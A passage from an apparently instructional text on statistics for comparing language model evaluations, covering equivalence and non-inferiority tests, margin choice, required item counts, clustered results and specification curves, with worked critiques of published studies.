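A non-inferiority test fits such decisions better. It uses only the lower of the two tests in TOST, so a condition passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is at least -m. The new prompt passes, since 1.2 is well above -2. The same rule works for measures other than safety scores. Kim and colleagues wanted to show that two groups of documents led raters to rank translation systems in much the same order, and required a rank correlation of at least 0.667. The correlation was 0.778, but the lower end of its interval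 was 0.539, which they acknowledge does not meet their threshold.

Non-inferiority is also easier to show than equivalence. With 1,000 items, a 12% discordance rate and no true difference, an evaluator would show non-inferiority 57% of the time and equivalence, using TOST, 14% of the time. Evaluators may be tempted to switch to the one-sided test after TOST fails, so they should declare in advance which test they will use.

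The question is one-sided only if a higher score can't hide a different harm. Many safety benchmarks count a refusal as a safe response, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Suppose the new prompt is also tested on 500 harmless requests, and it makes the model refuse 40 that it used to answer and answer 10 that it used to refuse. The share it answers falls by 6 pp, with a 90% interval for the change from -8.3 to -3.7 pp. The prompt passes on safety but fails on helpfulness. An evaluator can require both by running one non-inferiority test on the harmful requests and another on the harmless ones. As in TOST, each test can use the 5% level because the prompt has to pass both.

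Other questions are two-sided. If a developer replaces the LLM judge that scores a benchmark, a stricter judge is as much of a problem as a more lenient one, because either would make new scores incomparable with old ones.

Non-inferiority tests can also let small losses add up. If each of five updates truly lowers safety by 1.5 pp and passes with a margin of 2 pp, a model that started at 90% ends at 82.5%. Comparing every update with the original version, not just the previous one, would reveal the decline.

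### Margins in language model studies

In 2026 studies of language models, researchers chose their margins in quite different ways. Kim and colleagues compared ratings of coherent and deliberately inconsistent translations. For *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate, on a 5-point scale, how faithful ten models' answers to 62 questions were to an expert's answers. The researchers converted the ratings into a percentage of deviation. They wanted to show that eight of the models, whose average deviations were between 77.6% and 80.5%, were equivalent.

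*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies models in which a router selects a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of text. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with five routing methods and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

| Study | Margin | Reason | Result with other margins |
|---|---|---|---|
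| Kim and colleagues | 3 points of 100 | About 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings, and less than the usual disagreement between raters | Equivalent at 3, 5 and 7 |
| Aledhari and colleagues | 5 pp of deviation | Much smaller than the gap between the two best models and the other eight | All 28 pairs equivalent at 5 pp and 24 at 3 pp, by the authors' count |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 0.03 in loss | Compared with the difference between two training runs (0.013) and the advantage of a larger standard router (0.033) | 5 of 10 pairs equivalent at 0.02, and all 10 at 0.03 and 0.05 |

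Only Aledhari and colleagues mention a decision, arguing that a difference of 5 percentage points would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. But they don't derive the number from that choice. All three margins are based on noise, the spread of the scores or another effect in the same study.

A margin of 5 pp looks small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 pp that Aledhari and colleagues cite, but less so compared with the 19.2 pp gap in their own results for professional knowledge. Their counts of equivalent pairs are also hard to reconcile with the confidence intervals in the paper. DeepSeek and Qwen both have an average deviation of 80.5%, with 95% intervals of about ±2.7 pp. With the unpaired test named in the paper, the 90% interval for the difference between them would be roughly ±3.2 pp, so they would not count as equivalent at a margin of 3 pp even though their averages are identical.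 A test that paired the models' answers by question would be more precise and might explain the counts.

In the routing study, the pair with the largest difference in loss (0.023) had a 90% interval from -0.030 to -0.017, which just touches the margin, so the result depends on the third decimal place. Ternovtsii and Bilak count this as a pass. They then repeated the calculation in a way that allows for similarity between neighbouring pieces of test text, and one of the new intervals reached -0.031. They describe that interval as lying within the margin, but its printed lower end is outside it.

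They treat the standard router's advantage of 0.033 as clearly outside the range of equivalence, but the 90% interval for that advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, which includes the margin of 0.03. The data show that the standard router is significantly better than the others, but not that it is better by more than the margin.

Equivalence on one measure doesn't guarantee equivalence on another. When Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of the routing variants on questions with right and wrong answers, only one of nine comparisons was equivalent within 2 percentage points. The variant with the lowest loss scored worst on two of the three tests, although all the models were so small that they performed close to chance. An evaluator who sets a margin for a convenient measure, such as loss, can't assume that the margin also limits changes in safety.

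Margins in different units are also hard to compare without converting them. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues trained a small model to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings, and claimed that listeners found it on a par with GPT-4o mini. Their margin was 0.25 on a 5-point scale, or about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. Aledhari and colleagues' margin of 5 percentage points corresponds to 0.2 points on such a scale, so the two margins are nearly the same size.

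### Margins taken from the data

Instead of choosing a margin, one can calculate the smallest margin at which the result would have passed the equivalence test. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this for several results in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* and explained why the calculation doesn't prove equivalence.

Zhang and Yang studied the effect of replacing an LLM judge with a newer version from the same family. Following a plan they had registered in advance, they had old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge, for example, was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. They then tested whether a difference in the versions' knowledge caused the gap. If it did, giving both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal should have narrowed the gap.

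On 128 proposals, the facts narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from -0.039 to +0.158. The effect wasn't significant, so the researchers wanted to know how large an effect they could rule out. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.050. The upper end of the 90% interval is then 0.060 + 1.645 × 0.050, or roughly 0.143, which is further from zero than the lower end. The result would therefore pass TOST only with a margin of at least 0.143.

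Any effect, however large or uncertain, will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough, so a test could never fail if evaluators were free to choose the margin to fit the result. In the same analysis, an effect of 0.214 standard deviations was significantly different from zero, but it would pass with a margin of 0.344.

Zhang and Yang therefore call these values "exclusion bounds". A bound of 0.143 means that the data rule out effects of at least that size, in either direction, at the 5% level. In repeated studies, the true effect would lie outside a bound calculated this way at most 5% of the time. The bound does not show whether the effects inside it are negligible. If someone had decided beforehand that effects smaller than 0.2 in either direction were unimportant, the same calculation would have supported a claim of equivalence.

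The researchers add that a result is inconclusive when its bound is larger than any defensible margin. Their example is a second attempt to close the gap, in which the judges received short descriptions of each proposal's real defects. An exploratory comparison of these descriptions with mismatched ones from other proposals gave the effect of 0.214. A registered replication with the Mistral judges, on 33 flawed proposals, gave -0.082, with a 95% interval from -0.493 to +0.329 and an exclusion bound of 0.427.

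An appendix to the paper describes this replication as inconclusive, but the main text and a table of results call it null. The appendix is right, because the interval includes 0.214, the effect the replication was meant to check, and so doesn't rule it out. The replication had 80% power only for effects of at least 0.588, more than twice as large. A reader who sees only the word "null" may conclude that the descriptions had no effect on the Mistral judges.

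Evaluators can be tempted to adjust a margin after seeing the results, even if they never calculate an exclusion bound. Suppose someone plans to use a 2 pp margin with 1,000 items but would settle for 3 pp if the first test fails. If condition B is truly 2 pp less safe, a difference they originally considered too large, the chance that they declare equivalence rises from 2.8% to about 23%. The claim "equivalent within 3 pp" would be correct, but anyone who hears only "equivalent" would be misled.

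The reason given for a margin may show that the results influenced the margin, or at least the argument for it. Aledhari and colleagues call their margin of 5 percentage points pre-specified, but justify it by a gap between models that they measured in the same study. Ternovtsii and Bilak likewise defend a margin of 0.03 with figures from their own experiments. Neither margin is necessarily wrong, but a dated plan would let readers check whether it was chosen before the results were known.

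### Are margins arbitrary?

One might object that declaring a margin only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. The data in the running example give no reason to choose 2 pp over 1.5 or 3 pp, and a developer who wants to pass has an incentive to argue for 3 pp.

Claiming equivalence without stating a margin still requires a judgement about which differences matter. Someone who writes that a model is "as safe as before" has decided that some difference is too small to mention. Readers can't dispute that threshold if they don't know it, as with the 16 claims about compressed models that Singh examined. When a report declares its margin, readers who prefer a different one can apply it to the reported interval.

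Evaluators can help by reporting results for several margins, especially ones smaller than the main margin. Kim and colleagues also tested margins of 5 and 7 points, but this adds no information because any result that passes at 3 must also pass at 5 and 7. Smaller margins would have been more useful. The 90% interval for their main comparison ran from -2.05 to +0.04, so the comparison would have narrowly failed at 2 points. Ternovtsii and Bilak did include a stricter margin, 0.02, at which half of their pairs fail.

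Reporting the exclusion bound beside the declared margin lets readers judge the result against any other margin. For the evaluation with 4,000 items, the evaluator could write that the conditions are equivalent within the declared margin of 2 pp, and that the data exclude differences of 1.7 pp or more. A reader who would consider a 1 pp fall in safety serious can then see that the data don't rule out a fall of that size.

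## How many test items does an equivalence claim need?

An evaluator who has a margin and a rough estimate of the discordance rate can calculate in advance how many items an equivalence test needs. In the running example, with a margin of 2 pp and a discordance rate of 12%, the test needs about 2,570 items if the two conditions are equally safe, and about 5,150 if condition B is really 0.8 pp less safe.

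To pass, the whole 90% interval has to lie inside the margin, so the observed difference has to be within

m − 1.645 × SE

of zero. With 1,000 items this leaves only 0.2 pp, which is why the test had a power of only 14% even with no true difference.

Suppose the true difference is zero and the evaluator wants 80% power. The observed difference may then miss the allowed range 20% of the time. It can miss on either side, so each side gets 10%. A normal variable lies more than 1.282 standard errors above its average 10% of the time, so the allowed range has to reach that far:

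m − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE, or m = 2.927 × SE.

The standard error is roughly √(discordance rate / number of items). Putting this in and solving for the number of items gives

number of items = 2.927² × discordance rate / margin²

= 8.56 × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 2,570.

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of items. A margin of 1 pp requires about 10,280 items, and a margin of 3 pp about 1,140. For 90% power at 2 pp, the evaluator needs about 3,250 items, because the 1.282 in the formula becomes 1.645.

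Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the same formula for a different unit, the number of times one has to train a model. They also give the power when the true difference, D, is not zero. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

power = Φ((m − D)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + D)/SE − 1.645) − 1,

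or zero if this comes out negative.

Planning for a true difference of zero is usually optimistic. The table shows how many items an evaluator needs for 80% power as the true difference approaches the edge of a 2 pp margin, with discordance fixed at 12%.

| True difference | Distance to the nearer edge | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 pp | 2,570 |
| -0.4 pp | 1.6 pp | 3,030 |
| -0.8 pp | 1.2 pp | 5,150 |
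| -1.2 pp | 0.8 pp | 11,580 |
| -1.5 pp | 0.5 pp | 29,620 |

At a true difference of -0.8 pp, the upper test almost always passes, and only the lower test is in doubt. The evaluator can let it fail the full 20% of the time, so 0.842 replaces 1.282, and the distance to the edge replaces the margin:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.12 / 0.012² ≈ 5,150.

Someone who planned for no difference and ran 2,570 items would have a 54% chance of showing equivalence in this case.

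### Why disagreement matters more than difficulty

The formula has no term for how hard the benchmark is. Singh illustrates this with two sets of exam-style questions: GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and the broader MMLU. The models in the study typically got 37% right on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. A compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 4.8% of GPQA items and 14% of MMLU items, so MMLU needs almost three times as many items, even though the models scored higher on it.

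Difficulty does limit how high the discordance rate can go. If a model scores 98% under both conditions, each condition has 2% unsafe responses, so at most 4% of the items can differ. About 860 items would be enough for a margin of 2 pp. Safety benchmarks on which models score very high therefore need relatively few items to pass at that margin, but the margin is often too lax for them.

The evaluator doesn't know the discordance rate before running the test, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 24 of 200 pilot items are discordant, the rate is 12%, but its 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%, which puts the number of items needed between 1,600 and 3,530. In experiments by Knopov and Shvai, planning with an upper confidence limit from the pilot substantially reduced the risk of running too small a study. Rates from other studies can mislead. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic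 problems, Singh found a typical rate of 7.7% between compressed models and their originals, but rates of 18% to 29% between two compressed versions of the same model.

### Checking a published table

Singh published a table of the number of items needed for each of eleven benchmarks, based on discordance rates in public records. The formula behind it has the same form as the one above, except that it uses 0.842 where the derivation gives 1.282, even though it assumes a true difference of zero.

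An appendix explains why the 1.645 comes from a one-sided test, which is right for TOST, but gives no reason for the 0.842. That value would give each of the two tests 80% power, so each would fail 20% of the time. They can't fail together, because the lower test fails when the observed difference is too low and the upper test when it is too high. One or the other therefore fails 40% of the time, and the whole procedure has 60% power. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) likewise defines the power of TOST as the probability that both tests reject.

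The published numbers are correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test but too low for an equivalence test, which needs about 1.39 times as many items. The last column of the table gives the corrected numbers.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical discordance | Items according to Singh | Items for 80% power in TOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
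| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
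| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| All comparisons | | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The margin is 2 percentage points and the true difference is zero. The MMLU-Pro row is based on only five comparisons, and the IFEval row on only eight. None of these benchmarks measures safety, so a safety evaluator can use the same method but shouldn't rely on these numbers.

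The correction matters for GSM8K, whose standard test set has 1,319 problems. That is more than the uncorrected requirement of 1,184 but less than the corrected 1,640, and using all 1,319 problems gives about 67% power. The correction also contradicts Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at the same margin. With 12% discordance, an ordinary test needs about 2,350 items to detect a 2 pp difference with 80% power, slightly fewer than the 2,570 needed to show equivalence.

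Singh's argument for pairing still holds after the correction. Across all comparisons, an evaluator who treats the two runs as separate sets of items needs 4.2 times as many items as one who pairs them, and 14.7 times as many on MuSR.

### What the public record of compressed models contains

The discordance rates come from Singh's 1,707 public comparisons, each on one task. Most involve quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. In 1,398 of the comparisons, members of the public compressed models from around 2023. The other 309 cover one company's more recent releases. The newer models changed much less, with a typical discordance rate of 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for the older ones.

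When Singh ran the tests at a margin of 2 pp, only 121 of the 1,707 comparisons were equivalent and 390 were significantly different (11 were both). The other 1,207 were neither, mostly because they included too few test items. This is partly because the record splits MMLU by subject, so 1,311 of the comparisons each cover only one.

Small tests also explain much of the study's best-known figure, that discordance is about five times the net difference (medians of 12% and 2.2 pp). If two conditions disagreed on 12% of items and had no true difference, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of 2.3 pp on 100 items, a fifth of the discordance rate, and 0.7 pp on 1,000 items, a sixteenth. Because the ratio depends on the number of items, multiplying a reported net difference by five is not a reliable way to estimate a discordance rate.

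The 145 comparisons with identical scores show more clearly how much an average can hide. Their median discordance rate was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so accuracy stayed at 42.9% although a third of the results had changed. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 1. But the standard error is 4.2 pp, so the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from -6.9 to +6.9 pp, and the identical scores don't rule out a sizable loss on other questions of this kind.

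### The audit of equivalence claims

Singh found 16 equivalence claims with no declared margin in research papers, model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with a model) and software documentation. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result rather than a limit set beforehand.

None of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, though three released them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore can't run a paired test or calculate the discordance rate. Five claims couldn't be assessed, usually because the source left out basic information such as the number of items or the original model's score.

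For the remaining 11, Singh took discordance rates from similar models in the public record and checked whether each test had enough items for a margin of 2 pp. Ten did, but the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, used 1,838 items when it needed an estimated 2,010. Singh classed this result as uncertain because a discordance rate at the low end of the plausible range would reduce the requirement to 1,364. The corrected formula raises that lower requirement to about 1,890, so the test was too small across the whole range. The other ten tests still have enough items.

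That is a fairly good record for developers who never stated a margin, but Singh assessed each claim by its total number of items, which for some model cards was 42,701 across several benchmarks. A total that large can support a claim about the pooled score and still leave a loss on one of the smaller benchmarks undetected.

The audit also shows how much the count of claims with too few items depends on the margin. In an earlier version, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and counted five such claims, then four after a further correction. Singh withdrew the figure of four ten days later because a measured result is not a margin.

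### When the winner depends on the calibration sample

In a separate experiment, Singh compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ. Both methods use a small sample of ordinary text, called a calibration sample, to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method, using the same five calibration samples for both. Testing the compressed models on MMLU and GSM8K gave eight comparisons.

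In five of the eight, which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample. For one model on GSM8K, GPTQ was ahead by 2.2 pp with the first sample and behind by 2.3 pp with the third. Singh had declared in advance that reversals in three of the eight would count as support for the hypothesis that the order is unstable.

Reversals are not surprising if the two methods are about equally good. If chance decided the winner each time, the same method would win on all five samples only one time in 16. Still, the reversals show that a single compressed copy of a model isn't enough to determine which method is better. Averages over the five samples were more stable, and in six of the eight comparisons the same method stayed ahead in more than 95% of resampled data sets.

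Adding test items doesn't solve this problem. MMLU has 14,042 items, but the choice of calibration sample changed scores more than the choice of items did. Testing one compressed copy is enough for a claim about that copy, but a developer who wants to claim that the compression method preserves safety needs to test several.

### A reporting standard in five lines

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should:

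1. declare a margin;
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. report the discordance rate beside the net difference;
4. compare the number of items with the number required;
5. release the item-by-item results.

Singh applies this to the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K above. A conventional report would give only the average scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller report adds that the two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the items, and that the test had 1,000 items when a margin of 2 pp required 2,730. The corrected formula raises that requirement to about 3,780.

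The last line is the most useful, because with the item-by-item results a reader can calculate the discordance rate, choose another margin and run the test. These results take up a few megabytes. For safety benchmarks, developers may not want to publish dangerous responses, but an item number and a mark of safe or unsafe would be enough for all these calculations.

The standard doesn't account for the choice of scoring rule, which can change the result, as Singh's own experiment with answer extraction showed. The required number of items is also valid only if the items are independent.

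### When 6,000 results are worth 2,000

Suppose an evaluator tests six models on the same 1,000 items under conditions A and B. The six paired results for each item partly repeat each other, because if condition B makes one model mishandle a request, it will often do the same to another. Entering 6,000 into the formula would therefore overstate the sample size.

The design effect measures how much this matters. If each item has k results, and ρ is the average correlation between changes on the same item, then

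design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. A change here means the -1, 0 or +1 from the standard error calculation. An item that every model fails under both conditions has a change of 0 for every model, so it doesn't add to the correlation.

With six models and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, and the 6,000 results are worth 2,000. If the pooled difference is -0.8 pp and the discordance rate 12%, the verdict changes:

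| Treatment of the results | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict at 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 independent results | 0.45 pp | -1.5 to -0.1 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 items with six results each | 0.77 pp | -2.1 to +0.5 | Inconclusive |

Each additional model helps less than the last, and new items would help more. With a correlation of 0.4, even a hundred models answering the same 1,000 items would provide less information than 2,500 independent results.

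The same calculation applies to reworded requests. If a benchmark has ten wordings of each request and the changes have a correlation of 0.3 within each request, the design effect is 3.7. The evaluator then needs about 9,500 wordings of 950 requests to match 2,570 independent items. Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error on a reading test, which corresponds to a design effect of nine.

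In practice, evaluators don't have to estimate the correlation. They can use a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of items by resampling the ones they have:

1. Make a table with one row per item, containing the results of all models under both conditions.
2. Draw 1,000 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the pooled difference from these rows.
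4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the differences. The values that cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% are the ends of the 90% interval.

Keeping each row whole preserves the correlations between models. Drawing 6,000 single results instead would break up the rows and give the interval that is too narrow. If the benchmark contains rewordings, the evaluator should draw whole groups of them. A shortcut for a pooled average is to average the six changes for each item and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

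### When the runs are the sample

A claim about a way of training or compressing models has to allow for variation between runs as well as between items. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an experiment by one of them that compared two training methods for an image model, with two runs of each. The models were scored on how well they told familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two average scores were within 0.006 of each other, inside the margin of 0.01, but TOST gave a p-value of 0.33, too high to support a claim of equivalence.

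In simulations based on the observed variation, the test, with two runs per method, showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require 12 runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on the variation among four runs, and its approximate 95% interval is 4 to 3,542.

When runs varied a lot in the simulations, 95% intervals computed by resampling only the items contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't improve this. Resampling the runs as well raised the figure to 84% with two runs per method and about 94% to 95% with five to eight. The researchers use the same resampled items for all the selected runs, which keeps the comparison paired.

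Repeated runs of a finished model are a separate case. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether encouraging twelve language models to reason at greater length helps them solve puzzles about rearranging lists. The encouragement raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 pp. They ran each condition three times, averaged each run, and applied TOST to the three averages with a margin of 5 pp, and found equivalence.

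Guo and colleagues warn against relying on this test. They had set the models to choose the most probable word at every step, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the computers serving the models. Three nearly identical runs provide little evidence of how the result would vary with other puzzles. The researchers call the equivalence claim "suggestive" until someone runs a paired test on the individual puzzles.

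The study had 5,000 puzzles for each model and condition. At a margin of 5 percentage points, a paired equivalence test would need only about 1,030 puzzles, even if 30% of the results changed between conditions. But the researchers had not kept a record linking each puzzle's results across conditions, so they couldn't run the test.

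## What is a specification curve, and what can be inferred from it?

A specification curve plots the results, from smallest to largest, of all the defensible analyses of one data set. For the running example, it would include both the fall of 0.8 pp and the rise of 0.4 pp, which differ only in how the evaluator treated the twelve unfinished responses. Simonsohn and colleagues posted their first draft of the method in November 2015, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2020.

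An analyst who follows the method will:

1. list the choices that lead from the raw data to a result, with the reasonable options for each;
2. form every combination of these options, and drop the combinations that are invalid or redundant;
3. run all the remaining analyses and plot the results;
4. test whether the results as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect.

Each complete combination of choices is a specification. To be included in the set, a specification has to fit the theory behind the study, be statistically valid, and differ in substance from the others. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of taking the logarithm of x + 1 or of x + 1.1, which are too similar to include both. Most summaries of a curve count every specification once, so including ten near-copies of one analysis would give that analysis ten times the weight. Some combinations also make no sense,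 such as leaving unfinished responses out and then choosing how to score them.

People can disagree about which specifications are reasonable, and the method doesn't settle that.

### A curve with eight specifications

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has three choices to make, each with two reasonable options. The evaluator can score the responses with a simple program or an LLM judge. Neither method can score unfinished responses properly, so the evaluator can either count them as unsafe or leave those items out. The evaluator can also give equal weight to every item or to every topic when averaging the scores. The weighting matters because 800 items are about general misconduct and only 200 are about weapons.

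These are the changes from condition A to condition B. All the unfinished responses occurred under B, and the table includes them among the items that got worse.

| Topic | Items | Program: worse / better | LLM judge: worse / better | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misconduct | 800 | 50 / 46 | 47 / 43 | 9 |
| Weapons | 200 | 14 / 10 | 14 / 8 | 3 |

One specification uses the LLM judge, counts unfinished responses as unsafe and weights the topics equally. The score then falls by 4/800, or 0.5 pp, on general misconduct and by 6/200, or 3.0 pp, on weapons, which averages to a fall of 1.75 pp. Two options for each of three choices make eight specifications. In order of size, they are:

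| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference (pp)** | -1.75 | -1.25 | -1.00 | -0.80 | -0.45 | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| **95% interval** | -4.3 to +0.8 | -3.9 to +1.4 | -3.1 to +1.1 | -2.9 to +1.3 | -2.9 to +2.0 | -2.5 to +2.6 | -1.8 to +2.2 | -1.7 to +2.5 |
| Scored by program | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Scored by LLM judge | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Unfinished = unsafe | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
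| Unfinished left out | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Equal weight per item | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Equal weight per topic | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |

This table is almost a specification curve. The plot replaces the top two rows with a panel that has the difference on its vertical axis and a horizontal line at zero. Each specification gets a dot at its estimate and a vertical bar for its confidence interval, and may be coloured differently if it is significant. The bottom panel is the grid of marks, aligned so that each specification's choices appear directly below its estimate. *SCA tutorial inferential* (Cosme, 2020) includes code for both panels and notes that some authors also highlight the analysis they had planned in advance.

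The grid shows that the order depends mostly on how unfinished responses are treated. All four specifications that count them as unsafe are on the left, and all four that leave them out are on the right. The marks for the program and the judge alternate, so the choice between them has much less influence on the order.

Comparing pairs of specifications that differ in a single choice shows the effect of each choice more exactly. Leaving out unfinished responses raises the estimate by 1.2 or 1.3 pp in all four pairs. Weighting topics equally lowers it by 0.3 to 0.8 pp, and using the LLM judge lowers it by 0.2 to 0.5 pp. Because the treatment of unfinished responses has the largest effect, the main question for the evaluator is whether an unfinished response is a safety failure, which the curve can't show.

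Real data can produce an equally clean split. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide from HBS RCS at Harvard Business School, estimates how much more foreign cars cost than American ones in a data set from 1978. Its 48 specifications differ in which features of the cars they adjust for, and the estimates run from $312 to $3,711. The 24 specifications that adjust for weight give the 24 highest estimates. Whether to adjust for weight isn't really an arbitrary choice, though, because comparing cars of equal weight answers a different question from comparing all cars.

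### When the plot gets crowded

Each additional choice with two options doubles the number of specifications. The best-known example of the method has 1,728, and *IPMAN* (2026) shows that nobody can read the full plot. Even with 144 specifications, readers can barely connect an estimate to the choices below it. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore plotted only 250 specifications, the 50 most extreme and 200 chosen at random. This keeps the plot legible but overrepresents the extremes, which make up a fifth of the plotted dots but only 3% of the full set.

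Another solution is to plot every estimate but show only the most important choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had AI agents reanalyse ten published papers in many ways. It marks only the three choices in each paper that most often overturned the result. To make the papers comparable, it divides every estimate by the published one, so a value of 1 means the agents reproduced the published effect exactly.

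If there are too many specifications even to calculate, the analyst can run a random sample of a few thousand.

### Hurricanes with feminine names

The example with 1,728 specifications comes from a dispute about hurricanes. In 2014, Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then published four critical letters, each of which analysed the data differently and found that the effect went away.

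Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind the original result:

- which storms to leave out, since Katrina alone killed 1,833 people;
- whether to measure femininity by ratings or simply by the gender of the name;
- which kind of regression to use;
- whether to predict more deaths in general, or only more deaths in severe storms;
- what to control for, such as the year.

The supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) lists the options for each decision, but multiplying them gives only 864 specifications, half the reported number. The list has six ways to exclude unusual storms. Twelve would give the reported number, and combining three exclusions based on deaths with four based on damage gives twelve. *IPMAN* reports that 144 specifications remain after removing both exclusion decisions, which supports this explanation.

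The estimates range from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a hurricane with a feminine name. Most have the same direction as the original study's estimate, but only 37 are statistically significant. The bottom panel shows that a negative estimate requires an unusual combination of choices, such as using the logarithm of the damage and not controlling for the year.

The curve also made part of the dispute unnecessary. The critics and the original authors disagreed about which storms to include and how to adjust for damage. But even with the original authors' choices on both points, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant. By Simonsohn and colleagues' count, the effect was non-significant in nearly 1,700 specifications and significant in 37.

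### Why counting significant results isn't a test

In the hurricane data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates are positive. They all come from the same 94 storms, so a coincidence in those storms can push nearly all the estimates the same way. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate studies. In the extreme case, an analyst who runs the same regression 1,728 times will get either all significant results or none.

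*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports 200 specifications, 198 of which give a negative estimate. The median is -0.533, close to the -0.474 that the study had declared as its main result. The study uses these figures only to describe how much the estimate varies. It deliberately doesn't count the specifications with a p-value below 0.05 as evidence, because the specifications depend heavily on one another.

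The running example shows how large the error can be. With 1,000 items, none of the eight specifications shows a significant change. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the four that count unfinished responses as unsafe show a significant fall, and the other four show no significant change. Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine such results, divides each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value, then divides the sum of the z-values by the square root of the number of z-values. The result here is -4.1, with a p-value below 0.0001.

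Stouffer's formula is valid for independent studies, but these eight specifications share almost all their items. If there were no effect and the specifications were independent, the average of their z-values would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35. Because they overlap so much, the standard deviation is about 0.93. The observed average of -1.44 is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and the correct p-value is 0.12.

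### How the joint test works

A formula for how 1,728 overlapping specifications vary together is hard to write down, so Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the data instead. They randomly reassigned the names among the hurricanes, which removed any connection between name and deaths but kept everything else, such as the skewed distribution of damage. They then ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets, which produced 500 specification curves showing what to expect if names have no effect.

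The procedure assumes that any hurricane could have received any name. In a language model evaluation with paired items, the labels can't move so freely, because each item has to keep one response under A and one under B. The evaluator should therefore:

1. toss a coin for each item and, if it lands heads, swap the responses under A and B;
2. run all eight specifications on the resulting data and summarise the curve in a single number;
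3. repeat this at least a thousand times;
4. calculate the share of shuffled data sets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value.

Swapping an item that got worse turns it into one that got better, and an unchanged item stays the same. In the running example, each shuffle will move about six of the twelve unfinished responses to condition A.

If the evaluator pools all 2,000 responses and shuffles the labels at random, both responses to an item may end up under the same condition. The differences in the shuffled data then vary by about 1.4 pp instead of 1.1 pp, and the test misses effects that it should find. If the evaluator instead tosses new coins for each specification, the eight results look independent and the test produces far too many false positives. As with the bootstrap, related results have to stay together, so one coin toss should determine the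 swap for all rewordings of a request and for all models that answer it.

To test a specification curve, its many estimates must be summarized in a single statistic. In their first draft, Simonsohn and colleagues used three alternative statistics: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the majority sign, and the share that have this sign and are significant. According to HBS RCS, the published version keeps the median and the share of significant results in the predicted direction, but its third statistic is the average z-value.

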